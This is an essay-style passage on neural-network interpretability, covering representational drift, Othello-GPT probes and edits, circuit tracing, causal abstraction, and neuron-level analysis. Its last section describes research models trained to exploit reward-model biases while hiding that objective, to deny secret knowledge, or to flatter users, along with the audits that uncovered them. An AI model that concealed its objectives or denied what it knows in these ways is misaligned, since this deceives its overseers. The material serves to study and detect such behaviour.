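Cells can change what they respond to without any intervention, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues reported following thousands of hippocampal cells for weeks while mice explored a familiar place. The sets of place cells active on any two days overlapped by only about 15 to 25 per cent. The cells that reappeared still responded to the same locations, and there were enough of them to decode the mouse's position. Gobbo and colleagues found that the locations their rats' place cells responded to shifted little between sessions six days apart, so the amount of change probably depends on the task, the time span and what researchers measure.

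Drift is a serious problem for labeling single neurons. A cell that fires at the east end of a track on Monday may be silent there on Friday, and a decoder fitted on Monday may fail even though the hippocampus still holds the mouse's position. Drift is less of a problem for an information-level description, which assigns the position to a component without specifying which cells carry it. Similarly, the text in a word processor stays the same when the operating system moves it in memory.

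That comparison works only if whatever reads the cells adjusts as their tuning changes. An operating system updates its records when it moves a word, but nobody has fully shown how the rest of the brain would do the equivalent. Enough cells might stay the same to guide behaviour, or the connections to other regions might adjust continually. Jou and colleagues' mice still avoided the correct area when light activated their cells after two weeks, so those cells were still linked to the behaviour, but the experiment did not track whether their tuning had drifted. An experimenter could activate cells again after their preferred location had moved. If the mouse acted as if it were at the new location, the rest of the brain would have adjusted to the drift. If it acted as if it were at the old one, the cells' tuning would no longer reliably indicate what their activity means to the rest of the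 brain.

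## Evidence from inside trained neural networks

Recordings from a brain cover only some of its cells, and what those cells respond to can drift. An artificial neural network has neither problem, because its neurons are small pieces of arithmetic in a computer program. Anyone who has the program can read every number in it, change any of them and run the same input again. Jonas and Kording had similar access to their game chip, but they could also check their conclusions against its design. The makers of a neural network choose only a general layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the connection strengths until the outputs are good. Researchers therefore have to find out what the components are as well as what they hold.

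The networks in this section are mostly transformers, the type behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or moves in a game, and passes it through a series of layers. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. The numbers that an input produces inside the network are its activations. A probe is a small program that researchers train to work out some fact from the activations. Probing is a kind of decoding, which doesn't show that the network uses the fact, so researchers also edit the activations to test whether it does.

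### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves depend on the whole board, which a list of past moves does not show directly.

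In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. It received only the names of the squares, such as A4, and was not given the rules or told which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. They also trained a version on games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so it could not have been relying on memorised games.

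They then trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that took a weighted sum of the activations was wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The same type of nonlinear probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on the untrained network, so the network's training must have supplied most of what the probe needed, rather than the probe working out the board for itself.

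### Editing the board

Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black may play on the empty square because this would trap the white disc. If the white disc were black, there would be nothing to trap in that row. So if Othello-GPT predicts moves from a record of the board, changing the middle disc to black in that record should stop it from predicting the move, unless another line makes the move legal.

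Li and colleagues made changes of this kind in 1,000 positions. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network finish its prediction. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it.

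In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are more convincing because the network was never trained on a game that led to such a board, so learned responses to familiar positions would not explain why it predicted the right moves.

### Mine, yours and empty

The simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong contents. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained simple probes to classify discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for probes trained to classify discs as black or white.

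A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. No weighted sum can pick out just those two combinations, because if "mine" raises the total on Black's turn, it also raises the total on White's turn. A simple probe that can read "mine" from the network therefore cannot convert it into "black".

Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the board. They changed a disc from yours to mine by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc from the record in the same way left an average of 0.02 errors.

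How impressive a probe's accuracy is depends on how much one could have guessed without it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what some simple part of the input already predicts, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

share recovered = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For Othello-GPT, one possible floor is 61.8 per cent, the accuracy Nanda and colleagues got by always guessing a square's most common state at that stage of the game. The ceiling is 100 per cent, because the moves determine the board. The "mine" and "yours" probe covers 99 per cent of the distance from floor to ceiling, (99.6 − 61.8) / (100 − 61.8), while the black and white probe covers 35 per cent. When Garg applied stricter floors, computed from the input text, to four well-known probing studies, some of their claims held up, but the text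 largely explained others.

### Where the board record falls short

Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, which would not happen if it always worked out the board first and derived the moves from it. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a rule of thumb might be enough to find them. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors. The network therefore seems to have at least two ways of finding legal moves, and a description that included only the board would be incomplete.

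A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games did much worse on a different test, based on the fact that two sequences of moves can lead to the same board and therefore allow the same next moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which this network predicted moves after one sequence that it did not predict after another leading to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. The championship network was trained on only about 112,000 games, so a shortage of data may partly explain its failures.

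Probes had still decoded the board from the championship network with about 90 per cent accuracy. This result is a problem for a common definition of "world model". According to *MetaOthello* (2026), many researchers now accept that a world model is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produces the data. An information-level description also requires the network's other components to use the representation as a record of the board.

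The original result does not depend on one type of network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board. To study the rules rather than the board, Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and measured how much Othello-GPT's activations changed from one move to the next. This measure distinguished a randomly chosen illegal move from a randomly chosen legal one about 68 per cent of the time. That is better than chance, but it doesn't show that any component holds the information that a move is illegal, because the network might respond in the same way to a legal but improbable move. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests for later work.

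### Dallas, Texas, Austin

With a board game, researchers know which contents to look for, but a language model could hold information about almost anything. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then find the capital, or it might have learned to say "Austin" after similar sentences.

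To find out, Lindsey and colleagues used a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. They trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", which are artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable topic. The researchers labelled features by looking at the text that activated them, grouped similar ones by hand, and traced how each group affected the others and the answer. Since the replacement only approximates the model, the resulting diagram is a hypothesis, which they tested by changing activations in the model itself.

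In the diagram, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model's answers changed to other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital produced an answer that was not a capital. Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

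The swap is strong evidence that the model used information about the state as an intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced Sacramento. But Lindsey and colleagues also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model seems able both to work out the answer from the state and to reach it directly from the city, much as the delivery robot had both a map and a store of saved routes.

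The same study has an example of planning. The model completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In another test, edits to the planned word changed the rhyme only if the researchers made them at the line break. These features are better candidates for options than the rat's decoded paths, because changing them changed what followed. It is less clear that any component compared the two words. Lindsey and colleagues also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

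The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The diagrams also don't explain how the model moves information from one token to another. Anthropic researchers later described this omission as a problem and began to address it. The omission is serious for an information-level description, which must specify both which contents are present and which components read them.

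### Swapping activations between runs

The Texas swap tested one step of a description. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a formal test for a complete description, called causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents as a theoretical foundation for this kind of research. Researchers write the description as a set of variables that affect one another and match each variable to part of the network's activations. The description is correct if changing a variable always has the same result as making the corresponding change in the network. They usually check this with an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one run of the network into another.

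Suppose the delivery robot's makers train a small network to decide whether the robot should set out or charge first. Its inputs are the charge needed to reach a room, the charge needed to get from there to the charger, and the charge in the battery. For the trip to room 12 these are 9, 12 and 18 per cent, and the network correctly outputs "charge first". It might add 9 and 12 and compare the total, 21, with the battery's 18. Or it might subtract 9 from 18 and compare the remainder, 9, with the 12 needed to get back. Both methods give the same decision for every input, so testing the network's outputs alone could not reveal which one it uses.

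An engineer suspects that a certain group of neurons holds the total. The engineer runs the network on other trips, copies that group's activations into the run for room 12, and lets the run finish:

| Trip copied from (out, back, battery) | Decision for that trip | If the group holds the total | If it holds the remainder | If it holds the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6 | Charge | 7 against 18: set out | 3 against 12: charge | Charge |
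| 10, 12, 30 | Set out | 22 against 18: charge | 20 against 12: set out | Set out |
| 5, 20, 20 | Charge | 25 against 18: charge | 15 against 12: set out | Charge |

In the first row, the network chooses to charge for each trip on its own. If it sets out in the combined run, the group cannot hold just the decision, nor can it hold the remainder. Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's output matches the prediction.

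The test can only rule out the rival descriptions we include in it. Here, a group that held double the total would also pass if the neurons that read it compared it with double the battery level. This doesn't matter for an information-level description, because doubling only changes how the network encodes the same content.

### Any network, any algorithm

A real network may spread the total over thousands of neurons that also hold other information, much as two numbers in the chess program held four facts. Researchers therefore look for an "alignment map", a rule that converts activations into the variables of the description and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the map can be.

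This is less surprising given how much a complicated map can compute. The activations usually contain enough information to recover the original input. A powerful enough map could recover the 9, the 12 and the 18, do the addition itself, and after a swap produce whatever activations lead to the output that the algorithm requires. The network would then pass the test because of the map's computation, just as the rock and clock satisfied Chalmers's first condition because of the labels. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores on language models with random connection strengths, which could not do the task at all.

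Maxime Méloux and colleagues found a related problem in very small networks. In "Everything, Everywhere, All at Once" (2025), they trained networks on simple logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, one part could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could pass the causal test.

A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), compares the situation with a 2009 brain-scanning study. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance, it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues argue that probes, learned features and even causal tests can similarly yield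 plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps, which use weighted sums and so can compute little themselves. But this restriction relies on the assumption that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues argue that without some such assumption there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Experiments on Othello-GPT gave some support to the linear assumption, but only after Nanda and colleagues found the right variables.

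Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, test it against specific alternatives, and report its uncertainty. A random network is an obvious comparison. If a method explains the random network as well as the trained one, its success is not evidence about what training produced.

These safeguards deal fairly well with the claim that anything can be matched to anything, but two simple descriptions can still both pass. This is sometimes harmless, since a network might compute both the total and the remainder. The descriptions conflict only if they predict different results for the same intervention, and researchers can then use that intervention to decide between them. If they can find no such intervention, it is hard to see what fact about the network they would still disagree about.

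### Neurons or learned features

Researchers must decide what to measure before they can list the contents of a network's components. Anthropic (2023) called the single neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The favoured explanation was "superposition", in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a combination of neurons, and each neuron belongs to many combinations. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activations into features.

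The disadvantage is that the features belong to the second network, which only approximates the first. In 2026, several groups argued for going back to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining what a model does takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper blames the muddled neurons of the early image network on faults in its architecture. When Cammarata corrected these faults without changing the network's size or training data, almost every neuron in its last layer became easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones, counting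 each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many jobs that look unrelated developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Cammarata admits that the 90 per cent figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the specialised sections of a related model raised its error in predicting text by only 2.9 per cent. Another AI model, given a short description of a neuron, could distinguish passages in which the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

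Very many neurons still remain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 models at the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a list that long would not be a usable description of the model. Someone would still have to find the larger components that the neurons make up.

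In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two unrelated questions, one about the fourth Gospel and one about password-cracking software. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, because the Gospel's author is John and the program is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

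Conversely, Anthropic researchers found features that all fired on the word "green" and favoured similar words, but had different effects on the model's behaviour. Labelling units only by what activates them can therefore make one job look like two, or two look like one. This supports Sloman's insistence on describing both a component's content and what the component does with it.

Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. So even if most neurons are easy to interpret, a stored fact need not be the content of any single neuron.

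### From concepts to beliefs

A label such as "Texas" names a concept, but only a complete proposition can be true or false. The concepts "Rome", "Naples" and "north of" are the same whether a model has the information that Rome is north of Naples or that Naples is north of Rome. In "Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence" (2025), Chalmers argues that researchers should try to identify a system's attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes, what it wants and how probable it considers something. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all of a system's important attitudes. That record would contain much of what an information-level description does, including a version of the distinction between content and role. He finds that probes, sparse autoencoders and the other current methods he considers all have weaknesses for this purpose.

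The Othello experiments partly meet his demand. "This square holds one of my discs" is a proposition, and the edits show that the network treats it as a fact about the game. The Dallas experiment shows that the model links Dallas to Texas, but the proposition that Dallas is in Texas doesn't appear in the diagram of features. Someone has to infer it from the effects of changing the features.

In "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling something in a language model a belief. The representation should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. Accuracy alone is too weak a test. In an earlier study, they found that probes trained to recognise true statements could fail when the statements contained "not". A probe that classes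 both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true has probably found something other than truth, such as whether words often occur together.

Othello-GPT's board record is accurate, and the network uses it. The question of whether the record works across different subjects hardly applies to a network that deals only with Othello. This is a reason for caution about the word "belief", but the information-level description doesn't need that word. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition would also be wrong for a stored goal, which is normally false until the system achieves it.

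Some networks seem to represent degrees of belief too. Cao and colleagues cite research on transformers trained on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. In these transformers, a weighted sum of the activations gives the probabilities that Bayes's rule would assign to those states. Because the researchers know the process that generates the data, they can tell whether the probabilities are accurate or merely consistent, which was impossible with the two-state machine considered in isolation.

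### Finding a hidden objective

An information-level description should help people predict what a model will do. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether looking inside a model gives better predictions than testing its behaviour. They trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model would not readily reveal that its objective was to please reward models. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, failed.

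The result is weaker evidence for looking inside because the successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team had neither. Someone who can search the training data may find documents about reward models without knowing anything about activations. Isolating the value of internal access would have required a fifth team that could search the training data and talk to the model but not examine its internals.

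Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with the same hidden objective and found features for the biases of reward models. These features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. They also affected behaviour that training had never rewarded. For example, the model often ended a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself, and suppressing the features cut the probability of this from about 48 to 12 per cent.

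When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", and most of the support for this answer came from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs. Training had apparently given the model a direct habit of mentioning chocolate as well as a general objective. These two causes would have been hard to separate through conversation alone. The distinction matters for predicting the model's behavior, because removing the objective might leave some of the habit.

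Later comparisons are less favourable to internal methods. In "Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models" (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information, such as the fact that the user was a woman, while denying that they had it. In most of their tests, the best way to discover the secret was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. This requires some control over the conversation but no knowledge of activations.

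Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger comparison in "AuditBench" (2026), using 56 models with hidden behaviours such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read activations sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to produce a wide variety of prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own stopped being useful once the agent had to interpret their results.

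These comparisons test current tools, so they can't show how well someone could predict a model's behaviour from a complete information-level description. But they show that varied behavioural tests are hard to improve on when the right prompt will reveal the hidden behaviour. Internal evidence has a clearer advantage when the conditions that would trigger a behaviour have not yet occurred, or when two mechanisms produce the same answer.

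Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons chosen by their descriptions usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but that comparing each neuron in a modified model with its original version helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous information about cybersecurity. These models did badly on questions about the subject, but most of the methods tested appeared to have hidden the information instead of removing it. If so, the same wrong answers could come from a model that lacks the information or from one that still has it behind a block, and only the second could start answering correctly if the block were disabled.
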